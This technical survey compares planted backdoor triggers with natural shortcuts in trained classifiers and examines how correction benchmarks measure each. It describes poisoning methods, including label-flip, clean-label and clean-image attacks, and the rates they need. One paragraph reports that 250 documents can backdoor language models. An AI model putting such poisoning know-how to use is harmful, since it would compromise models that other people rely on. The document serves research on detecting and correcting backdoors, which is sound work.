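# Backdoor Triggers and Natural Shortcuts in Benchmarks of Model Correction

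## Correction benchmarks and the two kinds of unwanted cue

Image classifiers trained on labelled examples can pick up features that have nothing to do with the task. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) caused this on purpose. They took synthetic pictures of birds from two classes, added a green box to 33% of the class 0 training pictures, and changed the labels of those pictures to class 1. The networks they trained on this data learned to classify most birds pictured with a green box as class 1.

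In the second case, the unwanted cue was accidental. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches lay beside the lesion in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, and the network learned to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), investigators in a study of moles in children had placed the patches next to healthy lesions.

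The green box and the coloured patch are both *cues*, input features that a model uses and should not. The green box is a *backdoor trigger*, a cue that someone plants in the training data, usually with false labels, so that anyone who adds it to an input can force a chosen output. A *label flip* changes an example's label to the *target class*, the class the attacker wants. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that carry the planted trigger. Papers often give the share of one class instead, and 33% of class 0 is only about a sixth of the training set if the two classes are equally large. The coloured patch is a *natural shortcut*, a cue that accompanies a correctly labelled class because of how people collected the data. A *simulated shortcut* falls between the two. Experimenters insert it into one class to stand in for a natural shortcut and leave the labels unchanged.

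### How a correction benchmark works

A *correction method* is a procedure that reduces a trained model's reliance on a cue. A correction benchmark takes a model that is known to rely on a cue, measures that reliance and the model's ordinary accuracy, applies the method, and measures both again. The first measurement is necessary because a method that does nothing will get a perfect score if the model never learned to rely on the cue.

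*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without the cue. A correction can lower it by disturbing features that the model needs for its proper task. This loss of correct behaviour on clean inputs is called *collateral damage*.

For backdoor triggers the usual measure of reliance is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write f for the model, x + c for an input with the trigger added, y for its true class and t for the target class. Then

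ASR = P( f(x + c) = t | y ≠ t ).

A corrected model can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered inputs. Suppose that 100 stop signs carry a trigger meant to make a model read them as speed limits, and that the corrected model reads 5 as speed limits, 60 as stop signs and 35 as yield signs. The ASR is only 5%, but the model misreads 40 signs. *Recovery accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the corrected model assigns to their true class, reflects all 40 errors and is 60% here.

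Natural shortcuts have no attacker, and researchers tend to measure them in other ways. An *insertion test* adds the cue to images of other classes and counts how often the prediction changes. When Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into malignant images, the network changed its prediction to benign for 69.5% of those it had classified correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and presence of the cue. For the ISIC images, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports accuracy for three such groups: cancerous, non-cancerous with a patch, and non-cancerous without one. Standard networks lose accuracy on the non-cancerous images without a patch. Mistakes on the fourth combination, a cancerous lesion with a patch beside it, would do the most harm, but the archive has no such images, so researchers can only get them by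 inserting patches.

The main families of correction differ in what they alter. Suppressing an internal direction filters the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, while the model runs, and leaves the weights unchanged. It requires a *concept activation vector* (CAV), a direction in those activations that represents one concept, here the cue. One way to get a CAV is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the cue from those of images without it, and use the direction it learns. Fine-tuning continues training with altered data or an added penalty, so that using the cue no longer helps the model; last-layer retraining does this for the final layer only. Weight editing changes chosen weights directly. Unlearning tries to undo the influence of the training examples from which the model learned the cue, once someone has identified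 them. Filtering removes suspect examples before training the model again, while reweighting keeps them but gives them less weight.

### Two literatures

Researchers built these methods for two different purposes, and for some years the work ran in parallel. Backdoor research grew out of computer security. Attacks on training data are older than deep learning, but the planted trigger in its present form goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on private test images. A dishonest firm could add copies of training images with a trigger and a false label. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On US traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it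 note made the detector classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits, while average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

They also found that a backdoor remained in one network after ordinary retraining for a new task. They retrained its last three layers, the fully connected ones, from scratch on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

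Defences followed, and then new attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 20 attacks and 32 defences at five poisoning rates, for 11,492 attack-defence pairings. It was built because earlier papers had used such different settings that comparisons between them were often unfair.

Research on shortcuts began with attempts to see what a classifier bases its decisions on. A common name for the problem, *Clever Hans*, comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, until an investigation in 1907 showed that it was reading the questioner's body language. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, also relied on an unintended cue. They computed heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed to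 a decision, and for some horse pictures these highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting it out lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network that they had fine-tuned on the same photographs. A benchmark therefore has to check whether a model relies on a cue, even when the cue is present in its training data.

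In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined the wider problem of shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They illustrate it with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It still did well on new test images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. The term "Clever Hans" is seldom formalised, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), but it refers to essentially the same problem.

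Methods for correcting models appeared in these same years. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised a skin-lesion network during training for giving importance to the coloured patches. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used CAVs to suppress such cues inside a trained network, and insisted that a Clever Hans cue is different from a backdoor.

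Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the customer's test images do not contain the trigger that activates it. It also misses a natural shortcut when the test images come from the same archive as the training images, because the shortcut still appears with the correct class and a model that uses it scores well.

### A first side-by-side study

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) studied both kinds of cue, using the same yellow square for each. They grouped the LISA traffic signs, which are video frames from a moving car, into five classes. For the Clever Hans condition, they placed the square on 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs in the training data and left the labels unchanged, so these are simulated shortcuts in the terms used here. For the backdoor condition, they placed it on 15% of the stop signs and relabelled those as speed limits. They used two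 test sets, one with the square on every stop sign and one with no squares.

Their network was ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing it with a fixed number of learned prototypes per class (ten in this study). Each prototype corresponds to a patch of a training image, and a heatmap shows which part the network matched. This design suggests an easy correction, which is to find and delete the prototypes that represent the yellow square. Gautam and colleagues did this, then retrained the last layer. The table shows the accuracy on stop signs at each stage.

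| Square in the training data | Stop signs tested | As trained | Prototypes deleted | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 100% of stop signs, correct labels | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| On 50% of stop signs, correct labels | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| On 15% of stop signs, relabelled "speed limit" | with square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
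| | without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

Before any correction, the network that learned the shortcut loses accuracy when the square is missing, whereas the backdoored network loses accuracy when it is present. A benchmark that reported only accuracy on signs with the square would make the first network look perfect and the backdoored one useless.

Gautam and colleagues judge that the deletion failed in both conditions, and for the same reason. ProtoPNet's own coarse heatmaps had linked the square to one or two prototypes. A sharper kind of heatmap, which the team developed for the purpose, showed that nearly all the prototypes responded to the square, so deleting a couple of them could not remove its influence.

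The two results differ more than that verdict suggests. The gap in accuracy between the two test sets is a rough gauge of reliance on the square. With the square on every stop sign, the gap shrank from 93.5 points to 50.6 by the end of the procedure. For the backdoor, it shrank from 95.0 to 93.1. We can't safely attribute this difference to the label flip, because one training set had the square on all its stop signs and the other on 15%, and the team deleted two prototypes in the first case and one in the second. Also, when every stop sign in training has the square, the network may learn little about what a stop sign looks like, so its 38.2% accuracy on clean signs may reflect that missing knowledge more than continued reliance on the square.

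The 50% condition is closer to the skin-lesion case, and its initial gap was only 5.4 points. That gap may understate the problem because the test sets had the square only on stop signs. They could not show whether the square would make the model mistake a yield sign for a stop sign, which an insertion test would have shown.

Having given up on deletion, the team turned to filtering. They used clustering algorithms to split the training images of the affected class into two heaps, with and without the square, on the basis of the heatmaps. They scored the result by F1, which combines how many of the marked images really had the square with how many of the squares the algorithm found; 1 is perfect. Here the order of the methods depended on the condition. SpRAy, the clustering technique of Lapuschkin and colleagues, which uses one heatmap per image, scored 0.91 on the backdoor but 0.45 and 0.04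 on the shortcuts at 50% and 20%. CoMVC, a neural clustering method that compared the heatmaps of all ten prototypes, scored 1.00 and 0.92 on the shortcuts and 0.57 on the backdoor. An older multi-view method, Co-Reg, did well throughout, with 0.99, 0.86 and 0.98. (The scores grade the sorting of the images, not a network retrained on the clean heap.)

The paper attributes SpRAy's good result on the backdoor to conflicting evidence in the heatmaps. A relabelled stop sign still looks like a stop sign, so its heatmap combines evidence for "speed limit" with evidence against it, which distinguishes it from real speed limit signs. A stop sign with a square and a correct label has no such conflict. If this is right, the label flip made the filtering easier, and SpRAy's score on backdoors is little evidence of how it would do on a dataset like ISIC.

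The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not isolate it because the labels, the share of marked images and the class of those images all changed together. The same problem arises whenever a correction method scores differently in the two conditions. The false labels may cause the difference, but so may the number of examples with the cue, how heavily the model relied on the cue before correction, or simply the use of different metrics, with attack success rate in one literature and worst-group accuracy in the other.

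## How the training data differ, and what the model learns from each

A training set might contain 1,000 correctly labeled photographs of traffic signs, 500 of stop signs and 500 of speed limit signs. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a yellow square to ten of the stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit", a poisoning rate of 1%. To simulate a shortcut, an experimenter adds the square to half or all of the stop signs and leaves the labels unchanged. The table shows the number of images of each kind.

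| Sign | Square | Label | Original | Backdoor | Partial shortcut | Full shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed limit | no | speed limit | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| speed limit | yes | speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | no | stop | 500 | 490 | 250 | 0 |
| stop | yes | stop | 0 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| stop | yes | speed limit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the backdoor data, the square contradicts the sign, and the label follows the square. A model that uses only the sign gets ten training examples wrong, and it can only get them right by using the square. In the shortcut data, the square, the sign and the label all agree, so a model can get every training example right from the sign alone, and using the square as well doesn't improve its accuracy on them.

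Both datasets lack the examples that would teach the model to ignore the square. The backdoor data have no stop signs with a square and the label "stop", and the shortcut data have no speed limit signs with a square and the label "speed limit". Correcting ten labels would repair the backdoor data, but repairing the shortcut data requires new images, which someone has to find or make.

The cue is also much rarer in a typical backdoor than in a natural shortcut. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They needed to poison about 75 images, or 0.15%. In the ISIC archive, the coloured patches lay beside nearly half of the benign lesions. Backdoor triggers in benchmarks can be more common than in a typical attack. The green box used by Bareeva and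 colleagues was on a third of the images in one class, far more than an attacker would usually need.

For some shortcuts, the training data contain at least a few examples of every combination of cue and class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes cues that come from how the data were sampled, such as a photographer's tag, from cues that accompany a class in the world, such as the water behind most waterbirds. Because some waterbirds stand on land, a collection of bird photographs can include a few images in which the background doesn't match the class.

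### A linear example

A model with three parameters is enough to show what the label flip does. Let the content c be −1 for a stop sign and +1 for a speed limit, and let the cue t be 1 if there is a square and 0 if not. The model computes

score = w_c·c + w_t·t + b

and predicts "speed limit" if the score is positive. The maximum-margin rule requires a score of at least +1 for every training example labelled "speed limit" and at most −1 for every one labelled "stop". Among all the weights that achieve this, it picks those with the smallest w_c² + w_t². The offset b carries no penalty.

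The backdoor data contain three kinds of example, and each gives a condition:

- speed limit, no square: w_c + b ≥ 1
- stop sign, no square: w_c − b ≥ 1
- stop sign with a square, labelled "speed limit": −w_c + w_t + b ≥ 1

Adding the first two conditions gives w_c ≥ 1, and adding the second and third gives w_t ≥ 2. Setting b = 0 lets both weights take these minimum values, so the solution is w_c = 1, w_t = 2, b = 0. The cue needs a larger weight than the content for the model to fit the false labels.

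In the partial shortcut, the marked stop signs keep their label, so the last condition becomes w_c − w_t − b ≥ 1. The weights w_c = 1, w_t = 0, b = 0 satisfy all the conditions, and with these weights the model's output does not depend on the square.

In the full shortcut, every stop sign has a square, so only two conditions remain, w_c + b ≥ 1 and w_c − w_t − b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2w_c − w_t ≥ 2. The point on that boundary closest to zero is w_c = 0.8, w_t = −0.4, which makes b = 0.2. The model uses both the sign and the square because two small weights are closer to zero than one large one.

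| Training data | w_c | w_t | b | Stop, no square | Stop, square | Speed limit, no square | Speed limit, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Partial shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Full shortcut | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |

Adding the square to a stop sign flips the backdoored model's prediction. Adding it to a speed limit sign only lowers the full-shortcut model's score from 1 to 0.6, which doesn't change the prediction. An insertion test that counts changed predictions would therefore not detect that this model uses the cue.

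Deleting the square also affects the two models differently. In the backdoor case, it takes the stop sign from +1 back to −1 and restores the true class. In the full-shortcut case, it weakens a correct prediction from −1 to −0.6. Setting w_t to zero has the same effect as deleting the square from every image. This correction leaves the backdoored model with exactly the right classifier, but the shortcut model keeps an offset of 0.2 that made sense only alongside the square. Its boundary now lies at c = −0.25 instead of 0, so it would misread a slightly blurred stop sign with c = −0.2. Correcting the shortcut model therefore also requires refitting the offset.

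The size of the cue also matters, but only for the shortcut. Suppose the square is more conspicuous, so that t jumps from 0 to 3. For the full shortcut, the same calculation gives a speed limit with a square a score of −0.38 and a stop sign without one a score of +0.38, so both predictions are now wrong. Both predictions flip at t = 2, where the square changes the input as much as the sign itself does. In the backdoor case, the trigger adds exactly 2 to the score whatever its size, because a fainter trigger gets a larger weight.

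### What the example leaves out

The zero weight for the partial shortcut is hard to reconcile with results from real networks. Nauta and colleagues' network relied heavily on patches that were missing from more than half of the benign images. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from this puzzle in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They use a similar toy dataset, with four kinds of point, in which the maximum-margin classifier also ignores the shortcut. They identify two reasons why models trained in practice use it.

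Models rely on the cue partly because real content varies. In a large dataset, some examples are hard to classify by content alone, and separating all of them takes large weights. A model can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many examples where it agrees with the label and content for the few exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. The other reason is that gradient descent, which trains by small steps, takes very long to reach the maximum-margin solution. Its early steps give the cue a weight that reflects how often it agrees with the label, and later steps remove that weight only at a logarithmic rate. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the images in which cue and label agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks relied more on the cue, even though duplicates do not change the geometry.

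When a cue is large and there are many noisy features, a model can rely on the cue even if another feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature gave the label perfectly, another was a cue ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model fitted every training example, but on new data it classified about 90% correctly where the cue agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. It had used the cue to fit the majority of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

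*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) derives a formula for the cue's effect in a noisy version of the partial shortcut, fitted by least squares. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the effect is zero if the content has no noise and positive if it has any. The linear example therefore holds only when the signs in the content are perfectly legible, which they almost never are.

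The maximum-margin rule has to fit every training example, so it gives a backdoor trigger a weight of 2 whether the attacker poisoned one image or a hundred. A model that minimises its average error can get a few poisoned images wrong with little effect on that average. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse the same three groups of examples with noise added, and ask how strong a trigger the attacker needs. For a linear model, the required strength grows as the inverse square root of the poisoned share, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. For a model with one quadratic feature that adapts to the data, the exponent is a quarter instead of a half, so the trigger only has to be about three times as strong. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case. In networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST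 and CIFAR-10, weaker triggers also sufficed when the features could adapt during training. A linear analysis therefore underestimates how easily a network picks up a rare trigger.

The example simplifies both conditions in two more ways. It leaves out networks' tendency to prefer features that are easy to learn, and a yellow square is easier to learn than the shape of a sign. It also gives the content and the cue separate inputs, which makes it trivial to remove one without the other. Real networks mix them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through all the layers.

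### Clean-label attacks

In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so nobody who inspects the data will find a wrong label. If the target class is "stop", the images with the trigger fall into the same row of the first table as the shortcut images. The only remaining differences are the attacker's purpose and, usually, the number of images.

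In the linear example, a partial shortcut gets no weight, so the simplest version of this attack should fail. Turner and colleagues found that it mostly did on CIFAR-10. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of correctly labelled images. Even when they marked 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model could recognise the marked images by their content, so it didn't need to learn the pattern.

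They solved this by making the content harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they changed each image slightly so that a separately trained classifier would tend to get it wrong, while a person would still accept the label. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images, the model's error on them stayed high throughout training, so the model had been relying on the trigger to classify them.

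The linear model can reproduce this. Suppose the marked images are labeled "stop", but the attacker has altered them so that the model reads their content as a value c′ between −1 and +1. The maximum-margin weight on the cue is then −(1 + c′). For an unaltered stop sign, c′ is −1 and the weight is 0, as in the partial shortcut. For an image that looks exactly like a speed limit, c′ is +1 and the weight is −2, as in the ordinary backdoor. The trigger flips a genuine speed limit once c′ is above zero, when the marked images look more like speed limits than stop signs to the model. The trigger's power comes from the conflict between content and label, which a false label creates most directly.

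When every image in the target class was marked, by contrast, Turner and colleagues' model in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* misclassified the entire class if the trigger was absent. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same result from an attack that altered a single pixel in every target-class image. The network had learned to treat the cue as necessary for the class. This is the full shortcut with a conspicuous cue, and it matches the 6.5% accuracy on unmarked stop signs in Gautam and colleagues' experiment.

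Better triggers have strengthened clean-label attacks, which were long considered weak. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still describes them as needing more poisoned data for a lower success rate. *Narcissus* (2022), however, synthesises a trigger from features typical of the target class and needs to mark only 0.05% of the training set. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed pattern that requires no training to design, and reaches success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 marked images, or 0.04% of the training set. The *Narcissus* trigger is hard to correct because its features are as persistent as the class's own, and attempts to remove it damage accuracy first. A benchmark that defines backdoors by their false labels would miss clean-label attacks.

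In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes labels but not images. The trigger is a feature that some of the images already have. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports success with as little as 0.1% of the data poisoned. In earlier attacks of this type, models tended to lose more clean accuracy at higher poisoning rates, as one would expect when ordinary test images can contain the trigger.

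Labels can also be false for only some of the marked images. In *Backdoor for Debias*, Wu, He and colleagues (2023) put a trigger on 5% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the share of those images whose labels they changed to the target class. The trigger's effect on accuracy grew steadily with that share. In a second experiment, on the face photographs of CelebA, they left the labels unchanged and added coloured triggers that were as common in each class as a natural attribute such as "male" or "young". Across 67 classification tasks, the resulting bias was close to the bias from the attribute itself. This gives some support for using simulated shortcuts in place of natural ones, as long as the frequencies match.

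### How few examples are enough

Yang and colleagues tested how many correctly labelled examples a network needs to learn a cue. They added one of seven patterns to between 1 and several thousand images of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have at least 50,000 training images. They measured a "spurious score", the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, the score rose markedly after only one to three examples, while clean accuracy barely changed.

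Three examples suffice here, while 1,250 failed for Turner and colleagues, but the two results involve different measures and different patterns. A rise of 0.1 in a probability often leaves the prediction unchanged. The noise pattern altered CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as the largest of Yang and colleagues' small patterns. The residual networks they trained on CIFAR-10 hardly learned that small pattern from fewer than 100 examples. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between pattern size and average score on CIFAR-10 was 0.98. This fits the linear example, where the size of a shortcut cue determines its effect.

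The team also tested natural cues using NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as autumn or grass. They removed all the training images with one setting, put back a few that showed a single class of object, and counted how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that class. Putting back ten images had a significant effect in five of nine trials. Rarity alone therefore does not distinguish triggers from natural shortcuts, even if the shortcuts researchers usually study are common.

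*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can plant a backdoor with high probability, provided the example is strong and points in a direction that the other training data hardly use. The attacker does not need to know those data. For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had seen far more clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents. A poisoning rate can therefore mislead if the size of the training set is not also reported.

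Once a network has learned a rare cue, deleting the examples that contain it may not help. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 100 examples of the strong noise pattern, then applied two deletion methods to exactly those examples. Incremental retraining continued training without them for another 70 epochs (passes through the data), as many as in the original training. Group influence functions estimated, to first order, how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without them. The spurious scores stayed about the same with both methods.

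The linear example suggests why retraining without the marked images fails. Every remaining example has t = 0, so w_t has no effect on the training error and gradient descent doesn't change it. Removing the cue's influence requires either a penalty on the weight or new images that contain the cue but have labels that contradict it.

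## Whether a planted trigger can be told apart from a natural feature

Clean-label attacks and simulated shortcuts can produce the same kind of training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing in the data or the trained model distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature unless one makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

### The trigger as one more feature

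Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. It works there because the statistician knows roughly how the clean data are distributed, for instance that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated the problem by pasting generated pictures of hats onto varying numbers of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Networks trained on these data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A few cats in hats are plausible in a photo collection, and if a detector flagged them, there would be no principled basis for leaving other coincidences in the data unflagged. The hat is both a clean-label trigger and a simulated shortcut, and only the intent of the person who added it could distinguish the two.

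They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Inserting a tennis ball into a picture can be enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to predict "deer". These examples support the argument less well than the hat does. A tennis ball defines the class "tennis ball", so a model should respond to it, even if it responds too strongly. Anyone who knows the task can see that, but even an expert on cats couldn't tell who added the hats.

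If the argument is right, every working defence relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's activations, and attackers have found ways to prevent this. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

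To make this precise, they define a feature φ as a function that equals 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for all others. Its *support* is the set of training examples for which it equals 1. The output function g_φ(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. "Output" here means the margin by which the model favours the labelled class. The *k-strength* is the gain from one more example:

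s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

One more training picture of a rare dog breed greatly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little.

The assumption is that no other feature with equally large support is as strong as the trigger. The attack's success makes this plausible, because the trigger has little effect on a model that never saw it in training and a large effect on one trained on all the poisoned examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

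For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the team trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data, usually half, to estimate how much each training example influences the output on every other. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often in these groups (20% for one attack), and trained a new network on the rest. Without a defence, recovery accuracy ranged from 11% to 76%. With this one, it was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, within a point of clean accuracy, which fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

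In one of the attacks that marked 5% of the images, the assumption failed at first. A random half of the data already contained so many marked images that adding more had no effect, and the measured strength was therefore close to zero. The argument for the assumption guarantees a steep rise only at some k, which may not be the k used for the measurement. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this. The detector could miss a common natural shortcut for the same reason. For example, a network trained on the ISIC archive may need only a small fraction of the images to learn the coloured patch fully.

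The detector also removes a fixed share of any data it receives. If nobody has tampered with the data, it will discard examples with some strong natural feature, as one would expect if triggers and natural features are the same kind of thing.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

If a trigger is just a strong feature, ordinary models should have backdoors too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a definition of a backdoor that does not depend on how it arose. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed way of altering inputs must make it assign most of them to a chosen class, and people must still recognise the original class. A *natural backdoor* meets these conditions in a model whose training nobody tampered with. The team searched 56 downloaded image and text models by adjusting a candidate alteration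 until it changed the predictions while staying small, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

One natural trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, makes an ordinary ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A patch trigger that an attacker planted in another ImageNet network covers 4.6%. In a text model that judges film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues conclude that ordinary models can be even more vulnerable than poisoned ones, because their triggers are smaller and harder to notice. But the two patch sizes aren't directly comparable, because the search shrank the natural patch, while the attacker chose the size of the planted one.

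Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, tested this explanation on language models for program code. They searched for triggers among variable and function names and found strings such as "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", which moved a piece of code up the results in searches for file-related code. They then looked for words that occurred unusually often with the target label in the training data, and every trigger they list contains at least one. Removing that word weakened a trigger much more than removing any other. Without "filename", for example, the average position of code containing the trigger fell from 31% of the way down the results to 41%. Chen and colleagues therefore see natural backdoors as a form of shortcut learning.

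The evidence supports this only in part. The five most biased words, used as triggers on their own, worked only slightly better than five random words, so the optimised combination must contribute a good deal. "Natural backdoor" is therefore a wider term than "natural shortcut". A search for triggers can return part of the class itself (such as antlers), a shortcut the model learned from biased data, or a string that hardly any programmer would write.

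Chen and colleagues also planted backdoors in the same kinds of model and found clear differences. On detecting vulnerabilities in code, planted triggers had an attack success rate close to 100%, while natural ones ranged from 3% to 74%. In the last layer of CodeBERT, one of the models, a planted trigger shifted the activations by an average distance of 7.8 and a natural one by 2.8. Inputs with the planted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean inputs. These differences may be due more to the triggers' strength than to their origin, because a trigger that nearly always changes the prediction is likely to move the activations further.

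### A test that compares features

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, needed to tell natural and planted triggers apart for a practical reason. Scanners for planted backdoors use the same kind of search as Tao and colleagues, so they raise false alarms on clean models. In one clean ImageNet network, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner turned 78% of hummingbirds into juncos, and the patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a natural trigger consists of features that distinguish the two classes anyway, while a planted one brings in features that have nothing to do with either. Their test has five steps:

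1. A scanner supplies a trigger that turns images of a victim class V into a target class T. The test also needs a few clean images of each class.
2. In a late layer of the network, find the smallest set of neurons for which exchanging activations between V images and T images also exchanges the predictions. This set represents the difference between the classes.
3. Do the same with V images and copies of them that carry the trigger. This set represents what the trigger changes.
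4. Compare the two sets. If the overlap exceeds a chosen fraction of the smaller set, the trigger counts as natural.
5. If the overlap is too small, use each set in place of the other. If the exchanges still produce the intended predictions for more than 80% of the images, the trigger also counts as natural.

For example, if the two sets have ten and six neurons and share five, the overlap is five sixths of the smaller set. The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can also act by suppressing the features of V without adding any features of T. A model counts as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

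Liu and colleagues applied the test to models from TrojAI, a US government competition to detect poisoned models, and to a few ImageNet networks. The table shows how many models the scanner flagged on its own and how many remained flagged after the test.

| Models | Planted trigger | Poisoned, scanner alone | Poisoned, with EX-RAY | Clean, scanner alone | Clean, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
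| TrojAI round 2 | polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2 | photo filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| TrojAI round 3 | polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3 | photo filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4 | polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4 | photo filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
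| ImageNet | patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

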